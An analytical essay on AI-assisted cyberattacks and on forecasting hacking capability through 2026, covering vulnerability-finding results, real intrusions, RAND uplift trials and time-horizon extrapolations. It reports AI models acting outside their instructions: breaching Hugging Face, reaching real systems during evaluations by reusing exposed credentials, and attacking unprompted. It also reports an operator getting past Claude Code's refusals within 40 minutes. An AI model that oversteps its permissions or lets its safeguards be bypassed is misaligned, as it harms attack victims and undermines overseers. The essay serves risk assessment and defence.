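Differences between the two projects can reconcile these results. Firefox is far larger than curl and changes constantly, while curl is one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI interprets the curl result as a sign that older models were already very good at finding flaws. But the result would look the same if curl simply had few flaws left to find, and we can't tell from a single project which explanation is right.

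### Better models or bigger budgets?

The number of flaws a company finds depends on how much it spends on the search as well as on the model it uses. Anthropic's partners had free credits, and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak added to the spending. If the 21 organisations tripled their spending that spring, a 20% improvement in flaws found per dollar would be enough to explain the 3.6-fold rise in May. The improvement would need to be somewhat larger in practice, because the easiest flaws are found first. If spending didn't change, the whole rise would have to come from better models. Nobody has published the spending figures needed to work out how much of the rise came from each.

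There is no comparison group either. A count from similar companies without access to Mythos Preview would help, though those companies could use GPT-5.5 from late April. Companies that have just joined a well-publicised security programme may also assign more engineers to the work, whatever model they use.

Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This slightly supports the spending explanation, but recognising a flaw that someone has already found is much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

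Epoch AI is more confident that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Both save human time, which is often the scarce resource. Palo Alto Networks saw a false-alarm rate of about 30%, so its engineers had to check roughly 1.4 reports for every real flaw. At a rate of 90%, they would have had to check ten. Cisco, which makes network equipment, warned that frontier models write fluent, plausible reports that are wrong often enough to make unreviewed output "worthless". It got better results by having the models make checkable claims and then check them.

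A fair guess is that increased spending explains much of the spring rise, and that better models made the spending worthwhile. This makes the rise a poor measure of the models, but that matters less to people who run the software, because the flaws were real however they were found and attackers can also spend more.

The surge has also lasted. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These figures don't continue Epoch AI's series, because they cover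 different software and don't separate serious flaws from trivial ones. But patching was clearly still speeding up half a year after the launch of Mythos Preview.

### How investigators know that AI took part

The logs on a hacked machine record the commands an attacker ran, but usually not whether a person or a model wrote them. Investigators need other evidence to establish that AI took part, and the quality of that evidence varies a lot between cases.

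The AI companies have some of the best evidence, because they can read what attackers asked their models to do. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which an AI agent had reportedly done most of the tasks, from reconnaissance to copying out the data. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls this one of the first confirmed cases of its kind and says a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible. AI's involvement is about as well established here as in any attack, but the estimate of how much of the work it did comes only from Anthropic.

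In a second case, a skilled operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 with help from ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models sped up exploit writing and automated the reconnaissance of hundreds of servers. Claude Code refused at first, but 40 minutes later the operator had bypassed its safeguards and was attacking live systems. The models let one person do the work of several, though CSIS stresses that the operator still directed every stage.

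Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the dangerous users now differed from the rest in how well they coordinated the parts of an attack, and no longer in technical skill. The sample includes only users Anthropic caught, so it may well miss the most careful ones.

Google Threat Intelligence Group investigates intrusions at other companies as well as misuse of Google's own models. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, described attackers moving from early experiments to using AI on an industrial scale. A team member's summary, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026), adds that the team had for the first time caught criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The exploit certainly existed, but AI's involvement is a judgement,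 and the help could have been anything from tidying the code to finding the flaw.

By September the group was describing faster operations. According to CyberInsider, the group found that one criminal had used a team of agents to build and launch a large-scale theft of login details in less than six hours.

AI models carried out some attacks that summer without a criminal directing them. In July, OpenAI models acting outside their instructions breached the AI company Hugging Face. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

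### The autumn of 2026

Google's next report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), came out on 16 November with the statement "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Its most striking discovery was a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The server hosted an AI system that read newly released software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed, and built attacks on computers that hadn't yet installed them. It could then attempt those attacks without a person directing each step.

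This is the same race to install patches that Harrow Freight faced earlier, except that the attacker has an AI system. The more flaws AI helps software makers fix, the more patches such a system has to work from.

A captured server is strong evidence of what the attacker built but weaker evidence of what the system achieved. Google's researchers found data stolen from victims on the server, but they also found tools for searching networks and breaking into accounts, so the AI system may not have carried out every theft. The operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google didn't say how many organisations the attacks had reached.

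The word "autonomous" can also mislead. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5", where AI carries out several stages of an attack but at least one human operator is still involved. Google's statement also promoted its own AI defence product, which is a reason to treat its slogan more cautiously than its findings.

Eight days later, three NCSC officials made a similar but more measured claim in the agency's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the effects on victims ranged from outages to the compromise of whole systems.

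The NCSC's evidence that AI was involved is fairly good, because these tools try every internet-facing part of a target in quick succession, which no human team would bother to do. The agency named the six tools it had seen, two of which also appear in Google's November findings. The most common one was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

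But the officials gave no figures, and noisy attacks are the easiest to notice. If some attackers already have quieter tools, the officials have probably missed their attacks. The agency warns that future tools may be designed to prioritize stealth.

On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC announced a marked rise, officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. The two statements can both be true. Attackers who switch from manual methods to AI raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total. A marked rise from a low starting point could also be small compared with a surge of hundreds of fixes per update. And victims often discover or report a break-in weeks after it happens, so October's attacks would have been only partly visible at the start of November.

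Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an intrusion at a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker chose the target and asked a model to find a way in, without specifying which services to attack or how to do the reconnaissance. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found a flaw and exploited it. Loui could say what the instructions left out, so CrowdStrike had presumably seen them, which makes this better evidence of autonomy than most. But the agent's part, as he describes it, ended once it had gained access, which is only an early stage of the kind of attack that AISI's ranges test.

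### A trial with 157 people

Cases like these can't show what the same attackers would have done without AI. Finding that out requires comparing similar people with and without it. Researchers call the difference in their results uplift.

AISI commissioned such a study from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with a technical background. Half of them got access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked through challenges in attacking networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering a whole attack.

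AI helped less than one might expect. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The gains were generally not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them.

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect, so AI may still have had one. With 157 people split evenly, the margin of error on the difference between two completion rates can be as wide as plus or minus 16 percentage points, and it could be wider for the novices alone, who were only some of the 157. A trial of this size could easily fail to confirm a real gain of 18 points, which would matter a great deal if thousands of novices were trying.

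Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not statistically significant, and they are hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish at all, those novices probably took longer than the others and lowered the AI group's average speed, so the true gain in speed could be larger.

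Novices benefited most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" because the AI seemed to give people enough basic knowledge or motivation to get started but helped them less with the rest. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

### The same challenges a few months later

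By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, the models it used were out of date, so the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's human participants had eight hours.

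The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what trained people using chatbots could not do in 2025.

The reversal is striking, but no novices took part, so it isn't a second trial. The researchers had designed the original study, knew that each challenge had a solution, and could tell a hung process from a slow one. A real novice would also have to choose a target, get past any refusals and avoid being caught. Nobody defended the machines under attack either, and RAND says future tests must include defenders.

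The two studies differ in setup as well as in model. In the trial, a person typed questions into a chatbot and carried out its advice, so the person's mistakes and fatigue limited the result. In the follow-up, the agent ran the commands and read the output itself. RAND didn't test the 2025 models as agents or the 2026 models as chatbots, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from no longer relying on a novice. I suspect both mattered, and an attacker using a newer agent benefits from both.

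In one run, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. The run therefore slightly overstates the second model's ability. It also points to a practical danger, since a company that only partly cleans up after one break-in may make the next one easier.

### Skill and ability

Security writer Bruce Schneier's July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* distinguishes skill, which is what a person knows how to do, from ability, which is what that person can get done. The two were effectively the same for most of history, but computers have separated them. "Script kiddies", the hackers' term of contempt for people who run attack programs that others wrote, have had some ability without skill for decades. The distinction is useful for thinking about the two RAND results. In the trial, chatbots were used to give novices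 some skill, with modest success, while the agents in the follow-up supplied the ability directly.

Schneier worries about who these new attackers will be. Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to bring down bridges, but they rarely do, and he thinks this is because their long training also teaches them a moral code. People who get the ability without the training are often outsiders who aren't bound by any profession's rules. This is plausible, though skilled criminal hackers have usually had the training without adopting the moral code.

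The number of unskilled attackers matters because AI agents vary from run to run, so a defence that stops one attempt may not stop the next. More attackers will also target firms like Harrow Freight that nobody used to bother with. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that a defence that stops one unskilled attacker will stop them all, but that would be true only if they all tried the same thing once.

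The user's skill still matters. Schneier accepts that all the models do better when skilled attackers use them, and the companies testing Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 for defence found that they worked best alongside experienced researchers. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that attackers won't have the same learning curve, because they are already experts at exploiting software. But Schneier overstates how good small open models are when he writes that they, especially in groups, are just as good as the frontier ones, since even the leading closed models perform very differently from one another on hard exploit tests.

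### Is the real problem cheaper ordinary attacks?

After Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, CSIS argued that fears of autonomous AI attacks using new kinds of exploit were understandable but misplaced. It said the urgent problem, which it called "far more mundane", is that AI makes existing methods faster, cheaper and easier to use. Defenders who prepare for AI-built zero-days while neglecting passwords and patches, it said, have the wrong priorities.

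The essay has good evidence for its more mundane claims. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on phishing emails written by AI than on traditional ones. Of the intrusions detected in 2025, 82% involved no malicious software, and many attackers logged in with stolen or leaked passwords. Criminals' own AI tools often disappointed them. For instance, two families of ransomware had the same encryption flaws because both used templates from the same AI tool.

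CSIS also cites CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% between 2024 and 2025, and rightly adds that most of these attacks used existing techniques. The figure is also weaker than it sounds because it can rise when a busy criminal group starts using a chatbot for its emails, even if the group attacks no more often than before.

The essay makes three claims about what AI was not yet doing, and events since May have treated them differently.

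It says that AI had not changed attackers' basic methods. This has held up very well. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited that autumn, and said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it saw. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, likewise said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not change their goals. However, analysts told CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build new malicious software for each attack, which makes it harder to identify them by their tools.

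It says AI was not producing zero-day exploits at scale. Google's May finding is a single case, so this claim also stands. However, the claim is hard to test because an exploit seldom carries any sign of who or what wrote it.

The third claim, that autonomous attacks remained "largely aspirational", now looks outdated. Within about seven months, CrowdStrike had described an agent that found its own way into a healthcare organisation, Google had found a system that turned patches into attacks, and the NCSC was seeing agent-driven attacks across several sectors. People still chose the targets and set up the tools. CSIS had also written that human operators remained central to directing the models' work and checking their output, but in the Argentine case the human did very little of either.

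CSIS wrongly treated autonomy and novelty as one thing. It contrasted cheap, ordinary attacks led by people with exotic attacks run by machines, but the attack that followed was cheap, ordinary, and run largely by a machine. An agent can be useful to a criminal without a zero-day if it can check every entry point at ten thousand companies for flaws that attackers already know how to exploit.

The essay's view of who benefits most is also in some doubt. Following CrowdStrike, it expects moderately resourced groups to gain the most, because they have the skill to check a model's output but used to lack the staff to work at scale. That fitted the models of 2025, whose output needed a lot of checking. RAND's follow-up suggests that newer agents do much of the checking themselves, which would extend the benefit to less skilled people. Nobody has yet shown from real attacks that novices caused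 much of the autumn rise.

Even the claims that held up are weak evidence about the most capable models, because most attackers don't seem to be using them. Loui said that the groups CrowdStrike tracks do well enough with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacks of autumn 2026 therefore mostly show what people can do with cheap models and good scaffolds against neglected systems, not what they would do with a model that can build new browser exploits.

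## How far ahead can the trend be projected?

Most attackers in the autumn of 2026 used older or cheaper models than the best available. Anyone planning for attacks in 2027 or 2028 needs to estimate what the best models will be able to do by then. The simplest way is to extend the trend line that AISI and others have fitted to past models. This projection is a reasonable guide for about a year, though a single new model can still exceed it by a wide margin. A three-year projection depends almost entirely on assumptions that nobody can yet test.

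### Two years of doublings

If the time horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. With AISI's older doubling time of eight months, two years contain three doublings, so the best models of September 2027 would have a horizon of 16 × 8 = 128 minutes, or about two hours. With the newer estimate of 4.7 months, two years contain 5.1 doublings. That multiplies the horizon by about 34 and brings it to about nine hours.

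The ratio between the two forecasts doubles about every eleven months. After six months they are 27 and 39 minutes, close enough that test results might not show which was right. After three years they are 6 hours and 54 hours. Even the narrow range of doubling times that AISI got by leaving out one model at a time, 4.1 to 5.0 months, gives forecasts from 7 to 15 hours after two years.

A nine-hour forecast is also subject to all the conditions of the original measurement, including the simple scaffold and the token cap, and AISI says its horizons hold only for tasks similar to those in its narrow suite. A nine-hour horizon therefore wouldn't mean that a model could do everything at Harrow Freight that takes a penetration tester nine hours.

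### Mythos Preview against the curve

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a little over six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5. The faster curve gives a horizon of about 40 minutes for that date, but Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more in AISI's suite on every attempt.

That doesn't show that its 80% horizon is eight hours, since there were only six such tasks and the model failed some shorter ones. But 40 minutes is clearly too low. On a logistic curve with the slope of 0.6 assumed earlier, a model with an 80% horizon of 40 minutes has about a 32% chance of solving an eight-hour task and about a one in a thousand chance of solving all six, or one in seventy with a flatter slope of 0.4. To have even a 5% chance of solving all six at the assumed slope of 0.6, a model needs a horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, which the faster curve doesn't reach until January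 2027. On these assumptions, Mythos Preview arrived at least nine months early. This roughly agrees with Epoch AI's index, which mostly uses other tests and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with wide error bars.

Some of the gap may come from the starting point. AISI fits its line to several models, so the line need not pass through any one of them. If the line was at 32 minutes in September 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 fell below it, every forecast that starts from Sonnet 4.5 is half what it should be, and the figure for April 2026 should be 80 minutes. The error would stay at one doubling however far ahead the forecast runs, so every predicted date would be 4.7 months too late.

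The starting point can't explain the whole gap, though, because AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the fitted line itself. The line describes roughly how the best models have improved on average. A new release can jump by several doublings at once, and the line doesn't show when that will happen. AISI calls its exponential curve an imperfect model of past results, not a prediction or a fixed law.

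### Three curves through the same points

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Growth could also be faster, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, or it could level off as models approach some limit. These patterns look much the same over a short stretch of data but give very different long-range forecasts.

Suppose all three curves pass through 16 minutes in September 2025 and are growing at about AISI's faster rate at that point. The first levels off at eight hours. The second doubles every 4.7 months forever. In the third, the next doubling takes 4.7 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before it.

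| Date | Levelling off | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 2.8 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| March 2026 | 37 minutes | 39 minutes | 39 minutes |
| September 2026 | 81 minutes | 94 minutes | 111 minutes |
| September 2027 | 4.3 hours | 9.2 hours | 29 hours |
| September 2028 | 7 hours | 54 hours | about 3,800 hours |

From September 2024 to September 2026, the curves never differ by more than about 40%. METR thinks that the choice of tasks alone can put a single model's horizon wrong by a factor of two, so a handful of models over two years can't separate curves this close. By September 2028 the forecasts range from one working day to nearly two working years. (The eight-hour limit is only an illustration, and the results for Mythos Preview suggest that any real limit is higher.)

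On the faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.7 months, the next 4.23, then 3.81, and so on. These times add up to 47 months, so the horizon would become infinite in August 2029. The model would then succeed at least 80% of the time however long a task takes a person. It wouldn't be infinitely capable, but human hours would no longer be a useful unit for measuring its capability.

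The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, ran into this problem when it used METR's horizons to predict when AI would take over coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say the method has a huge weakness because nobody knows what horizon an AI needs to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the trend should curve upwards, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and they estimate how quickly that gain doubles. Speed-up has a clearer meaning than a horizon of 3,800 hours, but extrapolating it still requires a guess about the shape of the curve.

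The two models above AISI's trend line could reflect either faster growth or a one-off jump. A one-off jump of nine months would bring every later milestone forward by nine months, whereas a shorter doubling time would bring distant milestones forward much more than near ones. Later models' time horizons would help distinguish the two explanations, but AISI's tasks are too short to measure them. AISI's Zero Energy results show that progress continued, but success on one network can't be converted into a time horizon.

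### What keeps the horizon growing

A trend is more likely to last if its causes are likely to last. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that four things were driving AI progress: pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and code), reinforcement learning, more computing power when people use the model, and better scaffolds. He expected all four to continue through 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he reports that they have continued so far.

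Pretraining mainly raises general ability, and hacking skill has so far risen with it. Other evidence also suggests that general ability matters a great deal. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a single underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the differences in models' scores across general tests. The paper plots this factor against release date for the best models, and the points fall close to a straight line. It also cites a 2022 estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubles about every nine months. As long as companies keep paying for that growth, this part of the trend has a fairly well-understood cause.

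Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, as it can with most hacking puzzles. A developer can generate thousands of small targets, let the model try each one many times, and automatically reward the attempts that retrieve the flag.

Giving a model more computing power when it runs lengthens the horizon further, though AISI's token cap keeps much of that growth out of its trend. Better scaffolds can also produce large gains. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold for the same model reached 62%. The best scaffolds often use more computing power and include instructions written for the particular test, so an attacker couldn't expect the same gain on every task. Each better scaffold also raises the horizon only once, so this growth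 continues only if people keep finding better ones.

AI-assisted AI research is different because it could speed up everything else. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, each doubling should take less time than the last. This is the most plausible reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth.

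METR's estimate supports giving faster growth more weight, but it isn't precise enough to set a new doubling time for hacking. It is for one company and for AI progress in general. Putting it straight into the formula would halve AISI's doubling time to 2.35 months and raise the two-year forecast from 9 hours to more than 300. That would count part of the effect twice, because the models behind the 4.7-month figure came out while AI was already speeding up some research.

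### Slow feedback and expensive tokens

The growth could slow if the remaining tasks are harder to check. An attacker who loses access to Harrow's file server may never learn whether an alarm went off or somebody restarted the machine. A quiet operation that lasts three months yields only one result, and the attacker may not know which of a thousand decisions mattered. Models learn more slowly from results like these than from puzzles.

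Existing trends are weak evidence about such tasks because people choose tests that are easy to mark. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, list easily verifiable solutions among their requirements for a test. Progress may be uneven, since GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits but barely beat it on Irregular's evasion challenges. However, developers can speed up some of the feedback on such tasks. A simulated network with a working alarm system shows immediately when a model has set off the alarm, so avoiding a known alarm may be quite trainable, but avoiding an unfamiliar human analyst is harder to simulate.

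Computing power is another possible limit, both for training and for use. AISI very roughly estimates that a task that takes a person a 40-hour week needs billions of tokens, about a thousand times as many as a one-hour task. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price on Zero Energy, a billion tokens cost about $2,300, which is not much for a week of expert work. If the same relationship between task length and token use held for a task that takes a person a year, the tokens would cost about $3.5 million. An intelligence service might pay that for an important target, but a criminal gang would not pay it to rob Harrow.

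Prices will probably fall, and better models waste fewer tokens, so these sums are likely to be too high for future models. They suggest that cost is not a serious obstacle to horizons of about a week but might become one for horizons of a year. At AISI's faster rate, horizons would grow from a week to a year in a little over two years.

It is harder to predict when limits on training will take effect. The computing power used in training can't keep doubling every nine months forever, because the chips and electricity would eventually cost more than anyone could pay. When that growth slows, the horizon should take longer to double, unless better methods or AI-assisted research compensate.

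### Anthropic's six-week delay

Developers can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The run moved from November to January, mainly so that Anthropic could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no security incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

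Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project disagrees, at least about the effect on capabilities. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland (2026) says is probably a slight underestimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

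A six-week delay can have such a small effect because Anthropic stopped one training run but continued its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving training methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow the company more than the training delay does.

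Under the formula, a delay of s months multiplies the hacking horizon on any later date by 2^(−s/d), where d is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a delay that actually set progress back six weeks would lower the horizon by about 18%, and one that set it back two or three days would lower it by about 1%. Neither would be visible in test results. A delay by one company also has no effect on the best available capability if another company is ahead, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI's models led most published hacking tests.

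A single pause moves the curve to the right without making it less steep. To make it less steep, companies have to keep slowing down. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. The estimates of the effect all come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model:

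| Measure | Estimated delay | Until what? |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research |
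| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year | An "intelligence explosion" of AI improving itself |

The two superintelligence figures are from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that waiting causes little delay because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate the figure for the 15% cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, assuming the cap starts in January 2027. The cap is the only measure in the table that takes away something researchers can't easily replace.

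None of these estimates is about hacking, and they all rely on the same model, which may be wrong. But if hacking capability were also delayed by a full year, the horizon on a given date would be about a sixth as long as it would be without the delay. Whether governments or companies will accept measures strong enough to cause such a delay is a political question. Amodei considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", while Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. A forecaster can reasonably ignore the delays announced so far, but should allow for a small chance of a much longer one.

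### How earlier forecasts did

Pimpale and colleagues made one of the few careful forecasts that covered hacking, in February 2025. They worked in two steps, because they expected general ability to be easier to forecast than the score on a particular test. As a measure of general ability they used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The equations are

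rating = αt + β

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(γ × rating + δ)))

where t is the release date and the researchers estimate the four Greek letters from past models. The first equation says that the best models' ratings rise in a straight line. The second turns a rating into a test score along an S-shaped curve.

The researchers checked the method by forecasting the newest results from older ones and comparing the forecasts with the actual scores. The typical error on six general tests was about 9.5 percentage points. They then ran 17 models on Cybench, the collection of 40 contest puzzles, and forecast that the best model would score 55% in January 2026 with a simple scaffold and 66% with a better one. Their best guess for reaching 90% was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

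Models improved faster than forecast. Anthropic tested its models on 35 of the 40 puzzles and reported single-attempt scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025, and 100% for Opus 4.6, whose system card it published in February 2026. So the best score in January was at least 23 points above the more optimistic forecast, and a model passed 90% about ten months before the best-guess date and two months before the forecast interval began.

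The five missing puzzles could change this only a little. If both models had failed all five, Opus 4.5 would still have scored 78%, and Opus 4.6 would have scored 87.5%, just short of the mark. Published solutions to some of the puzzles may have been in the training data, which would have helped the models in a way the forecast didn't consider.

Pimpale and colleagues anticipated the main problem. They fitted their curves almost entirely to models that improved through pretraining, and warned that progress would be faster if models learned to use computing power much better while working on a task. That is largely what happened with reasoning models. Even so, their interval left more room for a late arrival than for an early one. Their checks covered periods as short as two months, so they had little evidence of how well the method would work over a year.

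Todd found that this miss was typical. He scored predictions made over the previous 18 months by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events). Almost everyone expected too little progress, and superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Only the company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they said would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

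The forecast closest to this subject was for METR's 80% horizon for software tasks. Most people expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked about right in October. His forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was much too low. He predicted 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers found wildly aggressive, was fairly accurate. Events moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

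Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new. Doing this with AISI's two doubling times would give a horizon of about four and a half hours after two years, half of what the faster trend gives. He also misread small gains at the bottom of a scale. On a steady exponential, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to dismiss as two percentage points.

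### Should forecasters now aim higher?

If everyone's forecasts have been too low, anyone who still uses the long-run trend, or a midpoint between it and the faster trend, is right to raise theirs. A forecaster who has already switched to the faster trend has corrected the main error, and raising the forecast further would correct it twice. Todd says that he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

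The forecasting record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasts about mathematics, programming and time horizons were all too low in the same 18 months, mostly because people underestimated the new reasoning models. This is closer to one shared mistake than to dozens of independent ones, so it is weak evidence about whether the next surprise will be upwards or downwards. Forecasters also underestimated what models can do on tests much more than they underestimated the effects on the economy. Most of them expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

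There is better evidence for somewhat higher forecasts of hacking capability in particular. New models beat AISI's trend even after it had shortened its doubling time, and Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that Zero Energy was solved much sooner than the institute expected. The forecasts were too low again, even though the people making them knew the data well and had already corrected themselves. Two or three such misses don't prove a lasting bias, but they are a good reason to extend a forecast's range further upwards than downwards.

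Forecasters can also overreact. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that its timelines had barely changed. In November, largely because of METR's estimate for Anthropic, all of its forecasters predicted that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Until then, even its most bullish member had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They may be right, but their forecasts could easily move back, because they shifted by a year or more largely on one uncertain estimate. METR's estimate had a range of 1.3 to 3, and the group said it had published quickly and might have made errors.

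A reasonable compromise is to accept the jump that has already happened but treat the growth rate as uncertain. Suppose the horizon in April 2026 was 2 hours 40 minutes, the lowest figure that fits Mythos Preview's results reasonably well. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would reach 40 hours, a full working week, in October 2027. If growth is twice as fast, that would happen in January 2027, and if the doubling time returns to eight months, in November 2028. Harrow plans to keep its new scheduling server for ten years, so even the latest of these dates falls early in the server's life.

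## What could more capable successors do?

The table lists eight abilities that would change what defenders have to plan for, ordered by how good the evidence for them was in December 2026. Harrow Freight needs this detail because it can't predict what kind of attack its new server will face just from a forecast that models will manage a week of expert work by 2027 or 2028.

| Ability | Evidence | Still missing | What would show it had arrived | What could block it |
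|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap exploits for the best-hardened software | Shown in tests, in part | Success on fully hardened targets, at a known price | Exploits for many such products at a published cost | Makers fix flaws faster than models find them |
| Analysis of closed-source products | Shown in tests | Results on large commercial products to match those on open code | A steady flow of confirmed flaws in such products | Attackers have no copy of software that runs only on its owner's servers |
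| Attacks nobody asked for | Shown in tests | An attack during ordinary work, with safeguards on | An incident outside a hacking test | Better training, isolation and monitoring |
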